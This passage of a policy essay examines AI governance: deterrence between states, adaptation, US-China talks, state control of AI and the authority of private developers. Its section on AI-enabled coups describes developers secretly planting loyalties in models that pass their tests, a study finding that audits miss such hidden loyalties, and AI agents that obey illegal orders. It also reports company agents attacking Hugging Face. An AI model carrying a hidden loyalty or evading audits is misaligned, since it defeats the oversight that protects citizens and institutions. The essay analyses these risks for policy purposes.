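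The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the nuclear balance of the Cold War. Both theories rely on vulnerability to keep the peace. But MAD threatens retaliation for a nuclear strike, which is unmistakable, while MAIM requires a state to act before the event it fears, based on a judgement about what a rival's project will become. In this respect, MAIM looks more like Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor than like MAD.

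That makes observation critical. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in 2025 that deterring superintelligence has an "observability problem", since a state that watches chips and data centres may miss a breakthrough in algorithms. False alarms would also be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that five of a hundred large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that spies identify 90 per cent of those but also flag 10 per cent of the harmless ones. They would raise about 14 alarms, and more than nine would be false. A government that acted on all of them would mostly be attacking projects that posed no such threat.

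Red lines are also hard to draw, because AI improves gradually and there may be no single event that everyone recognises as the start of a bid for dominance. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have reached its goal of an "automated research intern". A foreign government might see this as a step towards AI that improves itself, or as a useful office tool. A developer could also advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. States could agree on a measurable limit, such as the size of a training run, but they would then need much of the verification that MIRI's treaty requires.

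Sabotage could also lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race but warns of military escalation. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, states would be left with the threat of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable. Governments therefore face a tradeoff, because better security makes it harder for criminals and foreign spies to steal a model but also removes the milder forms of sabotage that MAIM depends on. The paper also predicts that deterrence would slow AI rather than stop it permanently.

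Attacking the leading project also does little to stop a capability if several others are only a few months behind. A four-month setback would leave the leader roughly level with the best open-weight models, and a state can't sabotage a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. But a short open-weight lag weakens the motive for an attack, because a four-month advantage may not be enough to dominate anyone. Deterrence matters most if one project can suddenly pull far ahead, perhaps because its AI speeds up its own development. The current lag doesn't suggest that this has happened yet, though it wouldn't reflect a breakthrough that a company had kept secret.

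### Adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is a mistake to plan for a sudden leap to dominance. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. Inventing a method is quicker than turning it into a useful product, and organisations then have to change how they work before the product has much effect. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, regulation and caution slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will have time to respond, and that much human work will become supervising AI.

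They therefore prefer resilience over non-proliferation. The knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so a government would need increasingly intrusive measures to confine them. Restricting AI to a few licensed companies would also concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few systems. One leak or one foreign developer could defeat such a policy, leaving a society that had relied on it with few other defences.

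The essay argues that misuse is often best stopped outside the model. An AI system asked to write a marketing email may not be able to tell that a criminal will use the email for fraud. Email providers can look for suspicious senders and links, whichever model wrote the message. The essay also favours incident reporting, whistleblower protection, competition among developers and more technical expertise in government, most of which would be useful even if its forecasts were wrong.

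Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, worries more about superintelligence but supports a similar policy. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), he proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as better ventilation against airborne disease, more secure software and tools for judging whether a claim is true. He thinks societies stay free more easily when defence is easy, because people then depend less on a powerful protector. If the defences work, this could offer a way out of Suleyman's dilemma between catastrophe and surveillance.

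Buterin doesn't rely on them entirely. In January 2025 he suggested that the world might also need the ability to cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. He favours adaptation but keeps a form of restriction in reserve, close to what the employees asked for in 2026.

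The rapid spread of hacking ability since then fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that non-proliferation is hard to maintain. Their expectation that automated tools for finding software flaws would favour defenders is now more doubtful. AISI reports that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. The essay's argument relies on slow adoption rather than slow improvement in capabilities, but a criminal can adopt a new tool much faster than a hospital can replace its software.

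An experiment that Epoch published in October shows why adaptation is difficult. Firefox's developers sometimes publish the code that repairs a flaw before users receive the update. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to work out the flaws from the published repairs, and it produced working attacks for six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would have had to click only once. The developers had already fixed these flaws, but users were still exposed until the update reached them. Slow adoption is supposed to give society time to adapt, but in this case it made the attacks possible.

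Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can be used against millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right, since a technology company with skilled engineers is far better placed to use an open model than a hospital is.

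Societies that rely on adaptation have to prepare before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that this gap has narrowed, leaving defenders less time. Six months may be enough for a large software company to find its worst flaws with a closed model and repair them before an open model can exploit them. It is much less likely to be enough to prepare for a new pathogen. The first Covid-19 vaccines took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast.

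Scher and colleagues make a similar argument against relying on adaptation. Attack may stay cheaper than defence for some technologies, and even where defence eventually wins, a dangerous period may come first. If AI gives many people a weapon of that kind, resilience alone will not be enough. This is a reason to treat some capabilities differently from others. Society can probably adapt to most uses of AI, including much cybercrime, and heavy restrictions on them would do more harm than good. The case for keeping a model closed is strongest where defences would take years to build, but the delay helps only if governments fund those defences.

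### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

Neither the American nor the Chinese government is offering to restrict the training of frontier AI. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explains the administration's position: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". He may be right, but each side in a prisoner's dilemma would say the same, and only a serious offer to pause would test his claim.

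The US and China are at least talking about AI. Their officials discussed it during trade consultations shortly before President Xi visited Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) then reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent says he expects it to cover testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command. The governments had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

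Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. The leaders' meeting lasted an hour and also covered trade and Iran, so it could hardly have replaced a detailed exchange between experts.

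On the same day, Trump told the other Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has offered open-source AI to developing countries as an alternative to expensive Western systems. A treaty covering open models would therefore require Trump to accept international limits he has publicly rejected, and Xi to give up a source of influence abroad. American controls on chip exports remain one of the main disputes between them, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports.

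The incident channel is a more modest goal that serves all three strategies. It could help defenders prepare for an attack and let a government explain an accident before a rival mistook it for sabotage. It would also give officials some practice sharing sensitive information, which any later verification agreement would require. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

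## Could a state that controls AI become the greater danger?

Restriction, deterrence and adaptation all need a government that can act, so some people conclude that the government should run the development of the most advanced AI itself. This would answer the complaint that private companies hold power nobody gave them. It would also revive Locke's fear, because the government that protects citizens would control the strongest means of dominating them.

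### The case for state control

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a government project. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his manifesto Situational Awareness, he calls it an "insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He expects superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. If he is right, building it is a matter of national defence, which is the state's first duty even under Hobbes's minimal contract. Democracies already put their armies under elected governments, so he thinks the radical proposal is to let chief executives command something more powerful than an army.

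Aschenbrenner's other main argument is that a private company probably couldn't protect a model's weights from an all-out Chinese espionage effort. He thinks adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers and physical protection that only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the stronger claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier developer. Outsiders can't easily check this, since any proof would probably be secret.

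But states lose secrets too. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb while working on the army's own project at Los Alamos. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from America's National Security Agency, and within weeks an attack using one of them disrupted British hospitals. The danger of theft is therefore a good reason for governments to help protect AI companies, but a weaker reason to own them.

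The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman also makes a case from the left for nationalizing AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he argues that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction while people's jobs and freedom depend on it. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he says he wants to expropriate a dangerous industry that is embedding itself in the "Security State", not rescue its owners. But public ownership alone would bring AI closer to the security agencies he distrusts.

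### What became of Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a prediction. He expected Washington to grow alarmed around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought this could happen without formal nationalisation, perhaps with the companies working for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

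No such project exists as of late 2026, though his deadline has not passed. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission. Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here* quotes the order as calling for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Department of Energy to work with national laboratories, universities and AI companies on a platform for scientific research, but it left the frontier developers privately owned.

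Leaders of AI companies have considered that the government could take over their role in building advanced AI. Early in 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, he added that this did not seem very likely "on the current trajectory".

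Washington became alarmed roughly when Aschenbrenner expected, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the government's response was much smaller than he expected. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It coordinates federal policy and is not a research laboratory (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*). Clayton has rejected a pause in AI development on the grounds that other countries would continue (KUNR, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026).

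*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* suggests one reason the forecast may be wrong. It argues that most military technologies do not resemble the atomic bomb, and raises the question of which hard step Washington could stop China from reproducing. If that step is making advanced chips, a government can restrict exports without employing any AI researchers.

### Degrees of control

Between leaving companies alone and owning them, a government has several choices.

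| Arrangement | What the government gains | American example |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A veto over unsafe activities | Airlines |
| Equity stake | A share of profits, sometimes votes | Intel |
| Compulsory orders | Priority over other customers | Defense Production Act of 1950 |
| Temporary operation | Day-to-day control | Railways, 1917–20 |
| Full ownership | Control and all the profits | Nuclear materials after 1946 |

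A state can own part of an AI company without controlling it. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake (Kalash, 2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*). Non-voting shares would give the public some of the profits but no say in what the company builds. A compulsory order gives the state control without ownership. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic early in 2026, Fortune described the idea as "a sort of soft nationalization", according to SoylentNews.

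Kalash argues that governments nationalise gradually, through subsidies, contracts, export controls and equity stakes, and that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. This definition is too broad, because it would also count American farming as nationalised. But he is right that a state can gain a great deal of influence without anyone voting on a takeover. He also warns against making the government a company's shareholder, customer and regulator at once, because it would then lose money by enforcing its own rules. He would put any shares in a separate public fund, with limited voting rights and barriers against political interference.

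An outright seizure would face legal limits. In 1952 President Truman took over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could grant that authority, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay the owners just compensation, and the "$20 and bus fare" that Ackerman proposes would probably not qualify.

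### The atomic precedent

American law has created a state monopoly over a new technology before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb programme from the army. The government came to own all fissionable material, such as plutonium, and nearly every plant that could produce it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon. Information about making weapons or their materials was secret by default, no matter who had thought of it. Private organisations still did much of the work under contract. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium works at Hanford.

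In the same law, Congress set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed".

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended part of the government's monopoly. Companies could now own and operate reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel for another ten years and never gave up its monopoly on weapons. Investors remained nervous until 1957, when Congress limited their liability for accidents. Aschenbrenner cites civilian nuclear power as evidence that private uses can flourish after a government project, and the history supports him on this point.

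It also supports his critics. The commission made bombs, promoted nuclear power and judged the safety of both. It assured people living downwind of its Nevada tests that they were in little danger, and in 1990 Congress voted to compensate many who had fallen ill. The joint committee was a weak check because its members largely shared the commission's enthusiasm. Congress did not separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion until 1974.

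AI would be harder than nuclear technology to nationalise, and harder to release to private industry afterwards. In 1946 the government already owned the nuclear plants, whereas private investors own today's AI companies. The 1954 act could rely on a physical difference between civilian and military uses that general-purpose AI models lack. Ordinary reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb.

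### Liberty in a narrow corridor

Some opponents of state control mainly doubt that officials would do the job well. In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer observes that people demand political control of every major technology, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. That is a reason to be suspicious of such demands, but few of those technologies could have threatened a state's survival. Even Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government project would be competent, though he thinks start-ups would be worse.

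The more serious objection is that a competent project could destroy the balance that liberty depends on. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe this balance in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), and Acemoglu summarises their theory in a foreword for the Atlantic Council (2024). He describes a graph whose horizontal axis measures society's power, meaning people's ability to organise, take part in politics and resist. The vertical axis measures the power of the state and the elites who run it.

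If the state is much stronger than society, it becomes what they call a Despotic Leviathan, which can impose its wishes without anyone's consent. If it is much weaker, the Leviathan is Absent, and nobody protects people from violence and extortion. Liberty develops only in a corridor between these conditions. There the state is a Shackled Leviathan, strong enough to act but under the control of a society that can challenge it. (This is the phrase Suleyman borrows when he defends a stronger nation-state.)

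Both state and society can grow stronger together inside the corridor, while outside it the stronger of the two tends to keep gaining at the other's expense. When the state takes on new tasks, people organise to watch it, and because they can watch it, they are more willing to pay taxes and hand over information. On this theory, the danger comes from a government's power growing much faster than society's, not from its greater capability alone.

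*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) traces countries on the graph and largely reproduces the book's account. China leaves the corridor after 1949 and Iran after 1979, while Britain and the United States stay inside. This is weak confirmation, since the language models probably learned from the book or discussions of it. The theory is more useful for organising history than for predicting when a country will leave the corridor.

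According to *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), AI could strengthen state surveillance and control, or it could give private groups so much capability that the state loses its authority. State control of AI guards against the second outcome but increases the risk of the first.

Society has power over the state partly because the state needs people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and still relied on a large network of informants. Software that can monitor calls and messages removes much of the need for those staff and informants. A government that needs workers and taxpayers also has to bargain with them.

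There is some evidence that AI already helps governments suppress dissent. Martin Beraja and colleagues, in "AI-tocracy" (2023), found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after episodes of unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But China was already far outside the corridor, so the study doesn't show that the same tools would push a democracy out of it.

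### When nobody can refuse an order

Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some commanders did not follow orders to drag legislators out, and the assembly voted within hours to end martial law. In August 1991 an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. One refusal is not always enough to stop a ruler. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, a Chinese general, would not lead his army against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed.

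Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Someone who helps build the systems could make them secretly loyal to a particular person, so that they pass their tests and serve the public until that person needs them. Or a few people could keep for themselves AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons, and use it to gain enough power to take control.

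Replacing people with AI can make an illegal order more likely to succeed, even if the machines have equally good values. Suppose the order needs ten commanders, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. All ten will obey only about 11 per cent of the time. Now suppose copies of one AI system replace the commanders, and the system is as likely to refuse as a single commander. Because the copies all make the same decision, the order succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

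Real commanders do not decide independently, so the example exaggerates the protection they provide. An AI system that refused illegal orders 95 per cent of the time would be a better safeguard than the ten commanders if the ruler could not retrain it or keep rewording the order until it complied.

The argument in "AI-Enabled Coups" has several steps, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

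| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Seizing power normally needs many people's help | Strong historical evidence |
| AI can replace most soldiers and officials | Partial for office work, little for soldiers |
| The replacements will obey illegal orders | An argument; much depends on their training |
| Developers can hide a loyalty in a model | Demonstrated in test models |
| A few people can keep a decisive lead | Partial: companies use models before release, but rivals follow within months |
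| These advantages are enough to take and hold power | An argument |

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that audits mostly missed hidden loyalties that researchers had planted in models, while monitoring the training data caught them reliably. That is a reason to let inspectors see how a developer trains a model as well as how the finished model behaves.

The argument that AI could help someone seize a state is probably weakest at its last step, holding the country. After capturing the capital, a usurper would need AI that could keep armies, power stations and tax offices running despite widespread resistance, and today's systems can't do that. But someone seizing power gradually would not need to replace the whole state. An elected leader who has already weakened the courts might need only enough automation to withstand a strike by officials or a mutiny by police.

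### Company leaders, and one project or several

The head of an AI company could use the same routes. A company that sells systems to the armed forces could hide loyalties in those systems, and its leaders normally see a new model before anyone else. Aschenbrenner thinks private chief executives might become able to overthrow the American government, and worries that an employee could go rogue unnoticed. Employees can also act as a check on a company's leaders by leaking, resigning or refusing to cooperate, but that check weakens if AI does more of their work.

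A president already commands soldiers, police and prosecutors, so he needs less help from AI to dominate a country than a chief executive, who has no army. But a president also faces courts, elections and a legislature that can remove him, while in some companies no one inside can dismiss the chief executive. Nationalisation therefore shifts the danger from people with little lawful force and few internal checks to people with more of both. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well those checks on the president work.

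The danger also depends on whether the government merges the competing companies. Forethought, the research group that published "AI-Enabled Coups", found in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* that the overall effect of a merger was very unclear. A single project would end racing among Western companies, but China might speed up in response. The project could spend more on security, but Forethought notes that it would not necessarily have fewer components to protect and might provoke larger attacks sooner. The clearest effect is that a single project would concentrate power, which is why the group tentatively opposes centralisation.

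More projects also mean more leaders who might be tempted to seize power. Suppose each project has a 5 per cent chance of having a leader who tries, and that nobody could stop the leader of a sole project. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries rises to 23 per cent. On these invented figures, five projects are safer than one only if rivals and public institutions defeat more than about 80 per cent of the attempts.

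Several AI projects could plausibly keep one another in check if they were close in ability, since each could help the authorities detect and resist the others. *AI centralization and the One Ring* similarly argues that having several projects could spread out much of the danger. Most competitors today are close enough for this, at a few months apart. But if one company's AI began to improve itself too quickly for the others to keep up, society would still face the temptations that come with having five projects, and the projects could no longer check one another.

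One compromise would let a single project train the most powerful base models but ban it from every other activity, leaving private companies to compete to turn the models into products. This would prevent a race in training and stop the project from using monopoly profits to buy influence. But the project's staff would still have the strongest models before anyone else, and a government would have to enforce the ban against its own project.

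States could also share control of AI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, despite worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power. Several governments would have to agree before anyone could misuse the project's AI, but if they did agree, dissidents would have few countries to flee to.

### Safeguards for a government that uses AI

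Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would begin by dividing control. No single official should be able to direct a large AI workforce, and governments should buy systems for critical work from several independent developers. A hidden loyalty in one product would then affect only part of the state. This costs money and makes the systems harder to coordinate, so defence ministries may resist it.

A second protection is to train AI agents to obey the law even when their user orders otherwise. "Law-Following AI" (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues for this and warns of "AI henchmen" that would carry out orders a human official would refuse. Such training could restore some of the protection that automation removes. It works best against plain crimes, such as an order to arrest legislators for voting. It would do much less against a ruler who changes the law first, and in an emergency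 people may dispute whether an order is legal. Someone also has to decide which interpretation of the law the system follows, and the executive should not be able to decide that alone.

Legislatures and courts need their own access to AI models. An oversight committee cannot judge how an agency uses a model if the agency has far better tools for explaining its conduct than the committee has for questioning it. Independent technical staff and comparable models would narrow that gap, though the history of the atomic committee suggests that members also need some independence from the programme they oversee.

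Finally, governments could accept limits on what they use AI for. A law might forbid automated surveillance of political opponents and require human officers to carry out arrests, evictions and the policing of protests. This would make government slower and more expensive, but it would preserve officers' ability to refuse. Acemoglu cautions that well-designed institutions cannot protect the corridor unless people are willing to defend them.

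Washington has so far given these protections little attention. Clayton's force has a mandate to keep the United States in the lead and, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), to "protect the interests and improve the lives of all Americans". Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that being first would help the government deal with the risks, particularly those from adversaries. That may be true of foreign dangers, but being first offers no protection against an American official who misuses the lead.

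The force's other named leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the office that manages the civil service. Like Clayton, all are presidential appointees, and the force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* says the force's charter covers AI risks, the reporting of incidents and ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. The force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play, so its report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement.

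If the report recommends a larger role, Congress will have a chance to set conditions. In 1946, it secured its own access in the same law that created the atomic monopoly. It would have less leverage if it approved the larger role first and asked for access later, particularly if the executive then had the better AI.

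## By what right do private developers make decisions that bind the public?

For now, the American government leaves most decisions about advanced AI to the companies that build it. These companies decide which dangers are acceptable, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it tested the hacking skills of the agents that went on to attack Hugging Face. They also write the rules their systems follow. In January 2026, Anthropic published an 84-page "constitution" for its model Claude, which sets out the values Claude should have and a few things it must never do.

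Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company takes a looser approach to guardrails than Anthropic because "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. Nobody elects the managers of chemical plants or newspapers either, yet most people accept that those managers may decide a great deal. The difficulty is to say which decisions a company may make alone, and where its right to make them comes from.

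### Three questions about power

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, separates three questions that people often treat as one. The table applies them to a company about to release a powerful model.

| Question | Lazar's term | What it asks about the release |
|---|---|---|
| Is the decision good? | Substantive justification | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? |
| Does the company make it properly? | Procedural legitimacy | Did it follow rules it had published in advance, and can anyone challenge the result? |
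| Does the company have the standing to make it? | Proper authority | Have the people who bear the risk authorised it to decide? |

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) illustrates the question of standing with a bail decision. Magistrate Smith may set someone's bail conditions, but Joe may not, even if he would choose fairer conditions and follow the same procedure.

*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) defines governing as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms of an institution or community. Search engines, social networks and chatbots do some of this, often by removing options instead of punishing people. Lazar imagines a virtual world, Pre-Emptopolis, whose software makes it impossible to steal, assault anyone or send a forbidden message. It needs no laws because nobody can disobey. Its residents could still ask what gives the designers the right to choose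 the rules, so a theory of authority that considers only coercion is incomplete. A chatbot that refuses a request is a milder case because the user can usually try a rival's product, which the residents of Pre-Emptopolis cannot do.

Lazar thinks good decisions are not enough to justify power over others. If one person has unchecked power over three others and uses it well, the three still live with the risk that he will stop. They are also not his equals, and they have no say in how the four live together. Good procedure helps, but it doesn't settle who should decide. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board that Facebook created to review its decisions about users' posts. He thinks the board's rulings are often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but says it has no authority to govern because Facebook set it up unilaterally.

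In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the law professor Gilad Abiri follows the political theorist David Beetham in using "legitimacy" as social scientists do, to mean that the people subject to a power widely believe its use is rightful. He notes that social media gave people far more access to audiences and information, yet the platforms still faced a crisis of trust over why a few firms should set the rules for speech. Public belief matters in practice because people cooperate more readily with rules they accept, but it is a poor test of whether a power is rightful. Abiri cites a Chinese study by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate.

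### Ownership and consent

A developer can argue that it built its model with its investors' money and may do as it likes with its property. That argument justifies many decisions, such as making a chatbot polite or not letting it write erotica. A newspaper's owner can likewise choose its editorial line. Customers who dislike the result can go elsewhere. But ownership does not include a right to endanger other people. Someone who owns a field beside a school may not store dynamite in it. The ability to go elsewhere also does little for people who don't choose the model, such as job applicants whom an employer uses it to screen.

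Users agree to terms of service, and even those who never read them could be said to consent by continuing to use the product. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume attacked a similar argument by philosophers who claimed that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its territory. Hume answered that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is not free to leave. He compared the peasant to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying aboard does not mean that the man accepts the captain's authority.

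Giving up a chatbot is much easier than emigrating, so Hume's objection is weaker against developers than it was against governments. It will become stronger if people come to need AI to keep a job or deal with a public office.

The more serious gap is that users can't consent for anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 million users and that releasing it gives each of the world's eight billion people an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, about 100 of them among users. Users might think, perhaps rightly, that the benefits to them outweigh the danger to themselves, but nearly 99 per cent of the deaths would be among people who never agreed to the risk.

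A defender of the companies can fairly reply that no society asks everybody's permission before imposing a risk. Drivers and factories endanger strangers every day, but they do so under speed limits and emission standards that a public body has set and can change. Asking everyone individually is impossible, which is a reason to decide collectively rather than leave the decision to the person who wants to impose the risk.

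### Expertise and good results

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and people often do well to follow an expert, but expertise alone doesn't give someone the right to decide for others. As the political philosopher David Estlund put it in *Democratic Authority* (2008), "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows best what will cure a patient, but still needs permission to operate. Knowing how to train a model is also different from knowing how much danger is worth accepting for its benefits. OpenAI and Anthropic employ people with very similar expertise, and their leaders still disagree about guardrails, which suggests they are weighing the same facts by different values.

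Some philosophers think the right to rule depends only on results. Richard Arneson, for example, argues that democracy has that right only because it tends to produce better outcomes than the alternatives. On his view, a company could in principle earn the right to decide by producing better outcomes than public institutions would. But it would have to show that it does so reliably, and at present developers choose most of the tests and publish the results themselves.

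Lazar allows an exception for emergencies, when unaccountable power may be the only way to meet a grave and urgent threat. Developers who say they must build dangerous AI because somebody worse will build it if they don't are in effect claiming this exception. At most, it would permit them to do so temporarily, and only if no less objectionable means were available. A company that relied on the exception would also have to support an arrangement that made it unnecessary. Some executives have called for such arrangements, but their companies continue to compete.

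### Public authorisation

Lazar himself argues that the right to govern comes from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he compares authorisation to consent and derives three conditions from the comparison. People must know what they are authorising, the authorisation must be public, and they must be able to withdraw it. Secrecy about what a model can do undermines the first condition. Publishing a model's weights makes the third almost impossible to meet, because a legislature that changed its mind could not recall the copies.

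Legislators know about AI, could forbid much of it, and have mostly chosen not to. One could argue that democracies have authorised the companies by this choice, and the argument has some force for ordinary business decisions, which companies make under general laws that a legislature wrote. It is much weaker for a risk of catastrophe that no legislature has voted to accept, and treating silence as permission repeats the mistake Hume criticised. The statutes that now bind frontier developers still leave them to decide largely for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that the standards President Trump signed with company leaders in September are voluntary. His signature on them is also not a decision by Congress.

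Authorisation by one country also leaves out people elsewhere who bear the risks. If Congress approved the release of a model that endangered people in Kenya, Kenyans would have had no more say than if the company had decided alone. No institution can represent everyone who bears the largest risks. National authorisation would still be a great improvement for that country's citizens, and it would create a body that other governments could bargain with.

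Surveys suggest that Americans are unhappy with the present arrangement but don't agree on who should make the decisions instead of the companies. Austin reports a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent wanted immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent wanted to pause AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place. In 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. But in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, 59 per cent had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively.

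*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than either the government or the industry. A voter can distrust the government's competence and still think that only an elected government may make the final decision, so the survey doesn't show that experts should rule. It does suggest that people would accept a new regulator only if it were visibly independent of the companies and the president.

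### What a company might owe

A company that lacks the right to decide alone still has duties, and three accounts try to explain where they come from.

The philosopher Thomas Donaldson, in *Corporations and Morality* (1982), imagined people who all work as individuals and are considering whether to allow large productive organisations. He argued that they would give these organisations legal existence and access to land and labour only if the organisations made consumers and workers better off, limited harms such as pollution and the misuse of political power, and respected basic justice. He concluded that corporations owe society what this bargain would require. The usual objection is that nobody made the bargain. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin wrote of Rawls's theory that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", and the same is true of Donaldson's. Donaldson can reply that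 the thought experiment only helps people see which terms would be fair. But then corporations' duties rest on ideas about fairness that people already hold, and people can't tell from those ideas whether a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable.

Mining companies developed a more practical idea in the 1990s, the social licence to operate. A mine with every legal permit can still fail if the people living beside it block the road, so it also needs their continuing acceptance. This licence is at least real, since a community can refuse it. But nobody issues it, so a company can choose whom to count as the community and take a lack of protest for approval. AI developers are also much less exposed to this kind of pressure than mines. People near a data centre can obstruct it, but someone harmed by a model on the other side of the world has no similar way to obstruct its developer.

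The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2016 that online companies which collect sensitive information from their users should be "information fiduciaries", with duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. The law requires doctors and lawyers to act with care, confidentiality and loyalty because their clients depend on them, tell them secrets and can't easily check their work. The argument fits chatbots well, because people tell them about their illnesses and marriages.

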